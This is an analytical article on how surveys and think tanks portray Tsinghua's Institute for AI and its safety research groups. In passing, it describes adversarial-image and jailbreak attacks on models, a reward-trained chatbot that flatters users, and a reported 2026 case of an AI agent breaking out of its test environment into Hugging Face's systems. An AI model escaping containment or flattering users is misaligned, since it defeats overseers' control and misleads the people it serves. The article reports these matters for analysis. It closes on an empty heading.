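# How surveys of Chinese AI safety research describe Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence

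## The institute, its research groups and the words the surveys use

Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence (THUAI) opened in Beijing in June 2018 to study the basic theory of AI. Several research groups that belong to it, or share professors with it, appear in outside surveys of AI safety research in China. These groups are commonly described as working on robustness (making AI systems hard to fool) rather than alignment (giving them the right aims).

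Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance, publishes the main series of surveys, *State of AI Safety in China*. These reports count papers and list the groups that produce the most. Concordia AI also publishes a newsletter on Chinese developments, including a *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Think tanks and researchers in the West have written their own analyses.

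### History and leadership

Tsinghua announced the institute on 28 June 2018, at a symposium with Google. According to Synced's *Tsinghua University Launches Institute For AI; Hires Google’s Jeff Dean As Advisor* (2018), Zhang Bo was the dean, and Andrew Chi-Chih Yao, a winner of the Turing Award (computer science's highest honour), chaired the academic committee. Dean, the adviser in the headline, joined the university's advisory committee on computer science, not the institute. Guo and Yu (2018) reported in *AI education booms as China cultivates talent* that the institute would promote basic theory, research across disciplines and closer ties with industry.

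Zhang Bo, born in 1935, belongs to the first generation of Chinese AI researchers. He graduated from Tsinghua in automatic control in 1958 and stayed on to teach. *张钹院士简介*, the university's official biography of him, also records two years as a visiting scholar in Illinois from 1980. He later became honorary dean, and Zhang Yaoxue took over as director, with Sun Maosong, a specialist in natural language processing, as executive vice director.

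In May 2019 the institute opened a Center for Fundamental Theories under Zhu Jun, a machine-learning researcher in the computer science department. At the opening, Zhang Bo announced a plan for "third-generation AI". Xinhua's *Chinese university aims to bring trust, resilience to next-generation AI* (2019) presented the plan as a way to build trust in AI models and prevent their abuse. A centre for big data intelligence opened in September, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Tsinghua University Unveils Research Center on Big Data Intelligence* (2019).

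Zhang, Zhu and Su (2020) set out the plan at length in *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence"). Their first generation is symbolic AI, which reasons with knowledge that people have written down. An example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Such systems can explain their steps, but they cope only with well-structured problems and complete information. The second generation is deep learning, which learns from data and can do without expert knowledge, but is opaque and easy to deceive. The first generation drew on knowledge, algorithms and computing power, the second replaced knowledge with data, and the third is to use all four. Zhang and colleagues describe two designs for it. One joins a layer of symbols, for reasoning, to a layer of vectors (lists of numbers), for perception. It uses knowledge to guide the step from vectors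 to symbols, so that the machine learns to recognise a dog by its legs, head and tail rather than by scraps of pattern, which should make it harder to fool. The other design keeps all processing in vectors, which computers handle fast, and turns words and facts into vectors too. Both designs aim to make AI safe by making it explainable and robust.

### Which groups belong to it

The research groups that the surveys name are harder to place than the institute's own centres, because they form around professors, who can hold posts in several Tsinghua bodies at once.

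The Tsinghua Statistical AI and Learning group (TSAIL), led by Zhu Jun, has the closest tie to the institute. Tsinghua University's *Jun Zhu* (2021) lists three posts for him: professor in the computer science department, assistant director of the Tsinghua Laboratory of Brain and Intelligence, and director of the institute's basic theory centre. On the 2020 article, he, Zhang Bo and Su Hang all give the institute as their only affiliation. But not everyone around Zhu is based there. His student Dong Yinpeng completed a doctorate in the computer science department in 2022, stayed as a postdoctoral researcher, and moved to the university's new College of AI in February 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Yinpeng DONG*. In May 2026, Tsinghua University (2026) introduced Zhu as associate dean of its Wuqiong (AI) College. A survey that sorted papers by the affiliation on the first page could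 therefore list work by one circle of collaborators under three different bodies.

The other two groups are connected to the institute through the Foundation Model Research Center, which the institute launched to study foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua Launches Foundation Model Research Center* names Sun Maosong as chief scientist, Tang Jie as director, and Huang Minlie and Liu Zhiyuan as deputy directors. Huang leads the Conversational AI group (CoAI), which works on the safety of language models. Sun and Liu work in the Natural Language Processing Lab (THUNLP). The announcement mentions neither group. It places Tang, Huang and Liu in the computer science department and lists only Sun as holding a post in the institute itself.

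CoAI and THUNLP share staff with the institute, but it is unclear whether either is formally part of it. The case for CoAI is weaker, since it rests on a deputy directorship in a centre meant to bring together experts from across the university and beyond. TSAIL can reasonably be described as part of both the institute and the computer science department. Crediting "the institute" with the output of all these groups therefore includes work that could also be credited to the department.

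### Other Tsinghua bodies with similar names

Readers of English reports are most likely to confuse THUAI with Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which is a policy institute. Tsinghua University uses the I-AIIG website to present an international governance forum, a hub shared with the United Nations University, and papers on topics such as what the public expects of AI and why some governments adopt it faster than others. The two institutes' staff listings still overlap, as the I-AIIG site includes a profile of Zhu Jun that gives his post at THUAI (Tsinghua University, *ZHU Jun*).

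Tsinghua founded the Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) in December 2020 to bring AI into industry, according to Xinhua's *Tsinghua University establishes institute for AI industry research* (2020). Its founding dean, Zhang Yaqin, is a former president of the search company Baidu and has been prominent in international talks on AI risk.

Andrew Yao, who chaired THUAI's academic committee at its founding, has his main posts elsewhere. He was already dean of the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS) when it took on a new undergraduate class in AI, described in Tsinghua University's *Artificial Intelligence Class Launched in Tsinghua* (2019). He also heads the College of AI, which opened in April 2024. Tsinghua University's *The establishment of the College of AI* lists "AI safety theory" among the college's future subjects. Yao's name on a statement about AI safety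 therefore doesn't show that THUAI was involved in it.

The easiest mistake in English is to confuse THUAI with an AI institute that the computer science department has had. THUAI is 人工智能研究院 and the department's institute is 人工智能研究所. The names differ only in their last character, and "institute of artificial intelligence" is a fair translation of both. Liu Yang, the former head of the department's institute, became vice dean of AIR, according to a Tsinghua University AIR newsletter.

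### Robustness and alignment

Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving correctly when something disturbs its inputs. The disturbance may be accidental, such as fog in front of a camera, or caused by an attacker. Xinhua defined robustness in 2019 as acceptably high performance even in the worst case. Its example was a photograph of a sloth, which an AI system might mistake for a racing car after changes too small for anyone to notice. Researchers call such a deliberately altered input an adversarial example.

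Let f be a classifier (a program that sorts images into categories), x an image and y its correct label. The classifier is robust at x, up to a limit ε, if f(x + δ) = y for every change δ to the pixels whose size is at most ε. A classifier can withstand thousands of random changes and still fail this test, because a single δ that causes an error is enough, and an attacker can search for one.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate such a search on Inception v3, an image classifier that correctly identified a photograph of the Alps with 94.39% confidence. Their group's method calculates which way to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error, makes a small change in that direction, and repeats, carrying some of the momentum of earlier steps into the next. After ten rounds, the picture looked the same to a human eye, but the classifier labelled it a dog with 99.99% confidence. Dong Yinpeng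 lists this momentum method first among his representative works, so the institute's manifesto uses an example from TSAIL's best-known line of research.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the networks rely on fragments of a picture. In a second network, VGG-16, they describe a single artificial neuron that responds most strongly to one detail of a bird's head. The network relies heavily on this neuron to identify birds. Doctored pictures of people, horses and beer bottles that contain a similar fragment also activate the neuron, and the network classifies them as birds. Defences exist, some of them from the same team, but Zhang and colleagues concede that most rest on trial and error and that new attacks have often quickly broken them. This is a large part of their case for a new theory.

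Alignment means making an AI system's goals and tendencies match what people intend or value. It can fail even when nothing disturbs or attacks the system. For example, if a company trains a chatbot on its users' ratings and the users reward flattery, the chatbot will flatter reliably, however anyone phrases the question. That chatbot is robust but badly aligned, and making it more robust would only make the flattery more consistent.

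Robustness and alignment are easy to tell apart in image classifiers, since a classifier that mistakes a sloth for a car has no meaningful aims. They overlap in language models. Developers train a chatbot to refuse requests for help with a crime, which is alignment, and then a user finds a contrived wording that gets the help anyway, which shows that the alignment training was not robust. Dong's Tsinghua University page lists a "safety alignment method" for large models under robust defence methods. Surveyors can put papers of this kind in either category.

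### One Chinese word for safety and security

English-speaking researchers usually separate AI safety, which concerns harm a system causes through its own faults or aims, from AI security, which concerns attackers. The Chinese term 人工智能安全 covers both, so translators have to choose between them, and they do so inconsistently.

Tsinghua University's English pages use two names for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings on the dangers of advanced AI that Yao, Zhang Yaqin and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell began in 2023. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* uses the name above, and Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) uses the Chinese name, 人工智能安全国际对话. AIR's English account of the 2024 session, Tsinghua University's *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others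 Sign Consensus* (2024), calls it the "Beijing AI Security International Dialogue".

Press coverage has the same problem. In *专访张宏江*, Cheng (2026) interviewed Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Zhang worries most about a model that does damage in the course of a task even though its makers meant no harm. His example was an OpenAI agent that broke out of its test environment in July 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most English-speaking researchers would readily call that a safety problem, but the English version, Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*, uses "security" throughout its headline and opening.

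For anyone counting papers, the more serious mistake is to include security work as safety research. The World Internet Conference has showcased a "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI platform that the Beijing company RealAI built on Zhang Bo's third-generation theory, with technical support from Tsinghua. The platform offers attack and defence tools, privacy technology and deepfake detection. All of these fall under 安全, which can mean "safety" or "security", so a search for the Chinese word would return them alongside research on systems that escape human control. The name of the university's newest body in the field is also ambiguous. In July 2026 Tsinghua reported the launch of the 清智人工智能安全枢纽, which can be translated as either the Qingzhi AI Safety Hub or the Qingzhi AI Security Hub.

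The 2020 article uses 安全 (safety, or security) in a sense closer to security. Zhang and colleagues ask why deep learning is 不安全 (unsafe, or insecure), and in the same sentence they describe it as fragile, open to attack and easily deceived.

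## How Concordia AI's reports count and place the Tsinghua groups

Concordia AI published its first *State of AI Safety in China* report on 23 October 2023, according to *AI Safety in China #4*, an issue of its newsletter. The report ran to about 160 pages and covered law, diplomacy and public opinion as well as research. According to the report, at least thirteen notable Chinese labs had released preprints on AI safety in the previous year. The count was broad and included research on explaining how computer-vision models work.

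At least two of the thirteen entries were at Tsinghua, namely CoAI and the Foundation Model Research Center, which THUAI had launched. Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) explained in the second edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* that one professor, Huang Minlie, had led all the relevant research at both. Anyone who counted entries in 2023 would therefore have counted his projects as the work of two Tsinghua groups.

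### How the May 2024 edition counted

The second edition, a set of 107 slides published in May 2024, used much stricter criteria. Zhou, Ng and Tse started from papers and preprints released between April 2023 and May 2024 with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. They kept a paper only if it studied a frontier model, which mostly meant a large general-purpose model or an AI model for scientific research. Their definition included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 but not the older GPT-3. They also excluded narrow systems they considered low-risk, such as the Go program AlphaGo, and most security research, though they kept studies of adversarial attacks on frontier systems.

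For each remaining paper, they recorded the last two or three authors listed. In machine learning, the senior researchers who guided a project usually come last, and Zhou, Ng and Tse call them "anchor" authors. A group qualified if at least one of its researchers was an anchor author of three or more papers in the dataset.

Whether a group is listed therefore depends on how many papers its most productive senior author has, not on the group's total. If two professors run a lab together and each is last author on two papers, with no overlap, the lab has four papers but stays off the list. A lab whose only professor is last author on three papers is included. A paper can also count for two groups if its last authors belong to different ones.

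Zhou, Ng and Tse counted nearly 15 papers a month over the last six months of their period and 6 a month over the seven months before that, or about 130 in all. A group could qualify with three papers, little more than 2% of the total.

To gauge quality, Concordia AI also checked whether the anchor authors reported earlier best-paper awards or nominations at nine leading machine-learning conferences, and whether they appeared in a Stanford University index of the most-cited 2% of scientists in each field. Six of the eleven groups had an anchor author with a conference honour, and seven had one in the Stanford index. Five groups had both, and eight, including CoAI and THUNLP, had at least one.

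Zhou, Ng and Tse conclude that the groups are probably producing high-quality safety research. The evidence for this is thin. An award for an earlier paper on translation, for example, shows that a researcher is able, but not that their AI safety work is good. The citation data stopped at the end of 2022, before the first paper in the dataset. They acknowledge that the measures are "incomplete and lagging" and encourage readers to judge the papers for themselves.

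### From thirteen groups to eleven

The list shrank from thirteen groups to eleven, although research was growing. Zhou, Ng and Tse removed five groups that had published too little relevant work since 2023, and merged CoAI and the Foundation Model Research Center into one entry because of Huang's role in both. To the remaining seven entries they added four: THUNLP, the Responsible AI team at ByteDance (the company behind TikTok), a computer-vision lab at Peking University and an AI security lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

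Tsinghua had at least two entries both before and after the revision. Huang accounted for both known entries in 2023 but only one in 2024, when THUNLP qualified through someone else's papers. The slides don't include that person's name. The identity matters for THUAI because it could be Sun Maosong, who holds a post at the institute, or someone based in the computer science department, such as Liu Zhiyuan.

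### Whether TSAIL was on the list

TSAIL, the group closest to the institute, is harder to find in the reports. Zhou, Ng and Tse include two of its papers in their survey of notable research. In one, researchers from TSAIL and the company RealAI tested whether doctored images could mislead the chatbots Bard and GPT-4V. In the other, TSAIL used a team of chatbots in different roles to attack systems in which several AI agents work together. This is one paper short of the threshold, though the full dataset may contain more.

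Concordia AI keeps the complete list in a separate database. The text of the slides includes ten of the eleven names, those of the eight groups with honours and the newcomers from Peking and Shanghai Jiao Tong. TSAIL is not among the ten. The ten include all four newcomers, so the eleventh group must have been on the 2023 list, and TSAIL cannot have joined in 2024. TSAIL was on both lists, only the 2023 list, or neither.

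If TSAIL was the eleventh group, none of its anchor authors had a conference honour or a place in the Stanford index, which would be surprising for a group led by a researcher as established as Zhu Jun. The natural language processing lab at Tianjin University is a better candidate. Zhou, Ng and Tse also describe two of its papers, and their list of acronyms includes the lab, CoAI and THUNLP, but not TSAIL. This circumstantial evidence suggests that TSAIL was not among the eleven. It is unclear whether TSAIL was among the thirteen in 2023.

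### The effect of leaving out smaller models

TSAIL could have done a good deal of safety research and still be missing from the list, because the dataset excludes most work of the kind it became known for. A paper like the one on the momentum attack would fail the frontier test today, however good it was, because its target was an image classifier. The study of Bard and GPT-4V also concerned doctored images, but it passed because its targets were large general-purpose models.

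A lab might publish ten papers on adversarial attacks in a year, eight on image classifiers and two on chatbots. Concordia AI's method would count only the two chatbot papers and leave the lab off the list. It would include a lab that published only three papers, all on chatbots and with the same senior author. The list would then understate the first lab's work on robustness without misrepresenting its work on frontier models.

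Zhou, Ng and Tse acknowledge that they excluded many safety-relevant papers on smaller models because they wanted a clearly defined dataset they could be confident in. They explain that interpretability made up a very small share of their papers partly because much Chinese work on it used models below the frontier. The same reasoning applies to robustness research on image classifiers. The limit therefore lowered the count of TSAIL papers, but the slides do not show by how much.

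The limit suits the series' purpose of following research on the risks of the most capable systems, but the list can mislead readers who treat it as a guide to who works on AI safety in general.

### The review of 2024

In January 2025 Concordia AI updated the figures in a shorter review, *AI Safety in China* (2025). The dataset now ran from April 2023 to mid-December 2024. Chinese institutions published about seven frontier safety papers a month in 2023 and 18 a month in 2024. Under the same rule of three papers with one anchor author, the number of key research groups rose from 11 in May to 24 in December. University labs made up most of the increase, and the number of company labs rose from two to five.

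Concordia AI noted that the monthly output of papers stayed steady during 2024 while the number of groups doubled. It took this as a possible sign that more researchers were making frontier safety their main concern.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the rise is that the period covered had grown from about 13 months to more than 20, while the threshold was still three papers. A professor who anchors one paper every six months has two after 13 months and three after 20, with no change in interest. At the monthly rates in the review, the dataset had grown to roughly 270 papers, about twice its size in May, and the number of groups had also roughly doubled. This explanation would fail if Concordia AI had counted only each researcher's most recent year, but the review mentions no such limit.

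The review shows that the field around the Tsinghua groups had become more crowded. It does not list the 24 groups, so it does not show whether CoAI and THUNLP were still included or whether TSAIL, with seven more months of papers to count, had been added.

### The 2026 edition

Concordia AI released its 2026 report on 14 July, along with an interactive website, according to the archive of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Gabriel Wagner, Erik Lindblad, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse wrote the report, which covers July 2025 to June 2026. The main figures appear in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia AI counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. It identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, co-authored about one paper in ten.

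The rise from 36 to 57 is 58%, but it compares two single months, and a conference deadline can easily raise a month's total. *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, supports the general level, putting the figure in Concordia AI's database at 50 to 60 papers a month by the middle of 2026. Its host describes this as more than ten times the output of 2023, which he remembers as a couple of papers a month. Concordia AI's own average for 2023 is seven a month, which makes the growth about eightfold.

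The number of groups rose only from 24 at the end of 2024 to 28, while monthly output roughly tripled. Many more groups should have qualified under an unchanged threshold, so Concordia AI probably raised it again, though it is also possible that nearly all of the extra papers came from groups already on the list. Either way, the four totals (13, 11, 24 and 28) do not form a trend, because the counting rule or the period covered kept changing.

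EconoTimes names no group except Shanghai AI Lab. Tsinghua probably has at least one of the 20 university groups on the 2026 list, since it had two entries on a much shorter list in 2024. The published totals don't show which Tsinghua groups qualified or on how many papers.

Universities feature heavily on the list partly for reasons other than the quality of their research. According to The Cognitive Revolution, China lacks the independent non-profit organisations that did much of the early work on AI safety in the United States, so professors do the equivalent work. Nick Corvino, in an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk that EconoTimes summarises, says that charitable funding is scarce and the rules favour established institutions. The method also favours universities because it counts publications, so safety work that a company keeps to itself adds nothing to its total. Zhou, Ng and Tse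 found that the internal practices of Chinese AI companies were largely opaque.

### Lists of groups, not rankings of institutes

Neither the 2024 slides nor the published figures from 2026 rank institutes. The 2024 list consists of research groups that passed a threshold, and a group with three papers has the same standing as one with twelve. The slides name the eight groups with honours in roughly alphabetical order.

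No single university has the most entries either. Of the ten groups named in 2024, Tsinghua, Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University have two each. These totals depend on which bodies Concordia AI combines into one entry. Had it listed CoAI and the Foundation Model Research Center separately, as in 2023, Tsinghua would have had three. The slides also combine two Peking University bodies, a centre for AI safety and governance and an alignment lab.

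THUAI is not one of the ten. A generous reader could still credit it with both Tsinghua entries, one through the centre it launched and the other through Sun Maosong's post. Under a stricter rule that assigns entries by the lead researchers' employer, Huang's entry would go to the computer science department, and the other would depend on who anchored the THUNLP papers. The institute could therefore be credited with two entries, one or none, depending on the rule used.

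Elsewhere, the reports identify people connected with the institute by other affiliations. Zhou, Ng and Tse introduce Tang Jie, the director of the Foundation Model Research Center, as chief scientist of the company Zhipu AI, where he said he was pursuing "superalignment", or keeping very powerful AI in line with human values. They add that Zhipu had not published any research on it. In the review of 2024, Concordia AI describes Sun only as a Tsinghua professor when it reports his call for datasets to test the safety or security of large models. The news site Sixth Tone's article on one of the reports includes a quotation about momentum at "leading institutions such as Peking University and Tsinghua University", which summarizes the lists fairly but does not mention the institute.

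Concordia AI may find it even harder to credit the institute in later editions, because Tsinghua's new AI safety hub belongs to the College of AI. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the hub plans to bring in researchers from abroad and send its own students to similar hubs in other countries. If Concordia AI counts the hub as a group, the hub's papers will add to Tsinghua's total under the college's name.

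### Concordia AI's own part in the field

Concordia AI is a social enterprise that works in the field it surveys. In the 2024 edition, Zhou, Ng and Tse disclose that it has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. They state that none of the consulting work was related to the report, and that no government or political group funds Concordia AI or is affiliated with it.

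Concordia AI lists building up technical AI safety research in China as one of its three areas of work. It ran what it describes as the country's first fellowship programme in AI safety and alignment, and it served as deputy chief expert on the safety committee of a government-backed industry alliance. It therefore has a reason to present the field as growing and its researchers as able, and the generous reading of the honours data in 2024 is consistent with that.

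Concordia AI also has ties to the people it counts. In December 2023 it chaired a session on frontier AI safety at a forum organised by Tsinghua and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and Zhang Bo, THUAI's honorary dean, was among the guests. It has a closer link with Shanghai AI Lab. The two worked together on a framework for managing AI risks in 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* A year later the lab stood out in Concordia AI's count for co-authoring one paper in ten.

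There is no sign that these ties changed any group's place. The three-paper rule leaves little room for favouritism, and Concordia AI publishes its database, so anyone can recount the papers. Before counting, however, Concordia AI must judge which papers are about safety, which models are at the frontier, and where one group ends and the next begins. The consulting fees are the hardest to assess, because the disclosure does not name the companies that paid them, and two of the eleven groups in 2024 were company labs, at ByteDance and Microsoft Research Asia.

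## How Western analyses judge Tsinghua's influence on AI safety

Concordia AI's lists show who publishes AI safety research, while Western think tanks have mostly asked which Chinese organizations influence policy and which of them foreign governments should talk to.

A group can influence AI safety in at least three ways: by publishing research that others use, by advising its government, or by speaking for its country in international talks. It can have one kind of influence without the others. For example, a laboratory can write widely cited papers that no official reads.

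### The search for China's equivalent of a safety institute

Britain and the United States set up government AI safety institutes in late 2023. China still had none when Elmgren and Guest wrote *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They looked for the Chinese bodies that did the most similar work. They describe a safety institute as having three functions: technical research, including tests of advanced models; standards; and cooperation at home and abroad.

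Elmgren and Guest read English-language work on Chinese AI governance, including Concordia AI's reports. They also searched Google and Sogou in Chinese and repeated the searches on government websites. They included bodies that performed at least one of the three functions and either belonged to the Chinese government or had close links to it. They included university and company groups only if these had unusually close connections to policymakers.

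They recommended CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, for tests of AI models, and TC260, a committee of the national standards body, for standards. They recommended Shanghai AI Lab for model tests, technical research and international cooperation, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and Tsinghua's I-AIIG for international cooperation.

Elmgren and Guest acknowledge that I-AIIG is less like a safety institute than some of the others, because it does policy research and not technical work. They include it because of its leaders and its meetings. Xue Lan, a public policy scholar, runs it, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is its honorary president. Both have warned of extreme risks from AI and know Chinese policymakers well. I-AIIG also holds a yearly international forum, and its 2023 session on frontier AI safety included participants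 from the American company Anthropic.

Elmgren and Guest do not mention THUAI, Zhang Bo or Zhu Jun in the body of their paper. They mention RealAI, the company where Zhang is chief scientist, once, for working with BAAI on an industry declaration about responsible AI. They deliberately left out most academic groups and refer readers to Concordia AI's database for them, so the omission is not a judgment of the institute's research.

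THUAI's absence is weak evidence about its influence on policy. I-AIIG is also part of a university and was included because of its connections. Similar connections at THUAI should have qualified it too, if the searches found them. They might not have, because Elmgren and Guest searched for "AI safety" together with words for testing, standards or diplomacy, and such a search could easily miss a laboratory that writes about adversarial examples.

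### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025 China launched a counterpart to the safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), at an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), published a few days before the launch, lists eight member institutions, including CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab, BAAI and "Tsinghua University", which is also the main contact point. I-AIIG co-hosted the launch. Four of the five bodies that Elmgren and Guest had recommended, all but TC260, therefore had some part in the association.

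The fullest account is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Communist Party documents. It describes CnAISDA as a coalition whose main job is to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, CnAISDA did not test models, and in mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own. Its leaders said it had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which department supported it.

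They call Tsinghua the "intellectual and organizational nucleus" of the association. Part of their evidence is that its address and telephone number are at the university, which shows who does the administration but not whose ideas prevail. The people are better evidence. Singer and colleagues single out three from Tsinghua:

- Andrew Yao of the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS) and the College of AI
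- Xue Lan of I-AIIG
- Fu Ying, who leads the university's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and announced the association to the English-speaking world in a newspaper article, although its website does not mention her

In a later article for AI Frontiers, the same three authors add Xu Wei, also of IIIS. Neither analysis lists a post at THUAI for any of these people or mentions Yao's early role on the institute's academic committee. DigiChina counted ten experts on the association's website, and the AI Frontiers article names six of them, so someone from THUAI could be among the other four.

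CnAISDA was still active in July 2026, when it organised a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). CISS and IIIS were among the co-hosts. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* had predicted that a new world AI organisation, which China's premier proposed in 2025, would replace CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

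These analyses agree about Tsinghua partly because they overlap. Elmgren and Guest wrote or co-wrote three of them. DigiChina relied largely on the association's website and launch programme. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, cites the Carnegie paper in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The address, co-hosts and job titles are easy to check, but the judgement that Tsinghua is the centre of the network comes mainly from one small group of researchers.

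### Tsinghua as a "top producer" of research

In the AI Frontiers article, Singer and colleagues also call Tsinghua "a top producer of safety-related research". They give no source for this, but figures from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, support it. By ETO's count, Tsinghua had authors on 588 English-language articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024. Only Carnegie Mellon University had more, with 646, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences came third with 494. Among highly cited articles, Tsinghua came first with 145, ahead of Carnegie Mellon's 126.

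Tsinghua produces many successful safety papers, but fewer that are cited across the whole field. Its safety articles averaged 56.5 citations, against 90.3 for Carnegie Mellon's. Its highly cited articles averaged 163, the lowest among the ten leading organisations for such articles.

The ranking also depends on what ETO counts. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023, ranks Tsinghua fifth, with American organisations in the other nine of the top ten places. Shifting the period by a year put Tsinghua second and moved the Chinese Academy of Sciences from outside the top ten to third. Chinese output was growing fast, but changes in the underlying data may also have contributed. ETO defines AI safety very broadly, including security and related concerns, and uses a machine-learning model to identify articles, which produces some false positives. ETO also excludes work published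 only in Chinese, which may lower Tsinghua's total.

Tsinghua's size explains some of the result. Ling's *'Basically a Chinese racket'* reports an analysis that counted 332 Tsinghua papers at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. A university that does that much AI research will rank high in most branches of the field, whether or not it prioritizes safety.

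"Top producer" is therefore a fair description of Tsinghua under a broad definition of safety. This does not show that THUAI is one, because ETO counts articles for whole universities. Tsinghua's total includes articles from TSAIL and from laboratories with no connection to the institute.

### Zhang Bo's views on AI risk

Of these analyses, Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* (2026) pays the most attention to THUAI's own leadership. It profiles Zhang Bo, Huang Tiejun of BAAI and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab. The writer chose them because they had spoken about safety more than most but had received less attention in the West than some of their colleagues. Huang and Zhou also represent the state-backed laboratories of Beijing and Shanghai, while Huang and Zhang represent the country's two leading universities. The writer included Zhang because of his statements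 and his standing at Tsinghua, not because of any measurement of his institute's influence.

Zhang was worried about AI before ChatGPT appeared. In a 2022 speech, he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when they came close to human intelligence, but that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He seems to have meant that engineers could not reliably control what neural networks do, rather than that the networks were resisting them. He thought fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) was already a serious danger, but dismissed the risk that people would use AI to make weapons.

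He wanted laws and public pressure to counter deliberate misuse. To deal with accidents, he wanted rigorous evaluation, supervision at every stage from research to use, and remedies prepared in advance. In 2023 he argued that the designers of autonomous systems should build evaluation and prediction into their work. The writer sees a resemblance to California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI, which require developers to set out how they will evaluate risks, but this doesn't show that either side influenced the other.

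Zhang also expects humans to lose control of machines more intelligent than people, and wants restrictions on them. He has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness", which the writer takes to mean something like long-term goals, awareness of its own situation and the ability to plan. But Zhang also holds that intelligence requires some freedom, so machines cannot be both intelligent and completely obedient. He has speculated that fully aligning a language model with humans would require self-awareness, and thinks this unnecessary because machine intelligence need not be like ours. These positions leave open how much control he would give up, and over which machines. The writer finds the views of all three men broadly reasonable but sometimes fuzzy.

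There are two reasons to read the statements with caution. RealAI sells products for protecting AI systems, so Zhang has a commercial interest in stressing the danger. Chinese experts also seldom contradict the party in public, though they have room to speak where it has not settled its position. But the three probably did not make their statements mainly to impress foreign audiences, since most come from Chinese-language sources, many of them speeches to audiences in China.

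The writer concludes that such speeches shape how the Chinese public sees AI, which is plausible, but offers no polling or other evidence. The profile also compares what the other two scientists say with the resources they commit to safety, and finds that Zhou's laboratory does a great deal of safety research and Huang's does little. It makes no such comparison for Zhang and THUAI.

### Influence through people, students and policy advice

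Much of the case for THUAI's importance rests on individuals. Singer and colleagues describe academics as one of the main channels through which policy ideas reach China's leaders. If that is right, the institute could matter without a formal policy role, as long as its people are prominent and move between institutions. Zhang is a founder of the field in China and has an industry role through RealAI, and Yao and Zhu Jun have ties to Tsinghua's other AI bodies.

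The argument from students is weaker. Singer and colleagues describe a Tsinghua programme that feeds China's leading AI start-ups and research institutions, but that programme, the Yao Class, belongs to IIIS. Dong Yinpeng's move to the College of AI is only one example of how Zhu's students can spread. A convincing case would need a record of where Zhang's and Zhu's students went and how many work on safety, which none of these analyses contains.

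There is more specific evidence that policy advice comes from other Tsinghua bodies. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired an advisory body to the science ministry that published ethical norms in 2021, including that AI should always remain under human control. Fu Ying led work on a set of AI principles as early as 2019. President Xi Jinping wrote Yao a public letter of praise, but for his scientific work, not for advice on safety.

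The same people and units dominate international dialogue. Yao co-founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Tsinghua University's account of the fifth meeting, held in London in 2026, mentions experts from the College of AI. CISS has held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019. In May 2026 the Chinese and American heads of state agreed to begin an official dialogue on AI. The unofficial talks may have helped make this agreement possible, but the order of events does not prove it.

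Access to policymakers also doesn't guarantee influence on policy. In April 2025 the party's Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring and emergency response systems. Singer and colleagues think that the experts behind CnAISDA may have influenced this, but also that the government backed the association mainly because it wanted a place in global discussions. Official vocabulary makes influence harder to judge. Elmgren and Guest cite the China scholar Matt Sheehan's observation that when the party calls for "controllable" AI, it has historically meant national control over the technology more than technical safety.

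It is therefore unclear how much I-AIIG, CISS and Yao's organisations have changed Chinese policy, but their access to officials and foreign experts is well documented. These analyses document THUAI's prominent public voice but don't document comparable access.

### Credit that stops at the university

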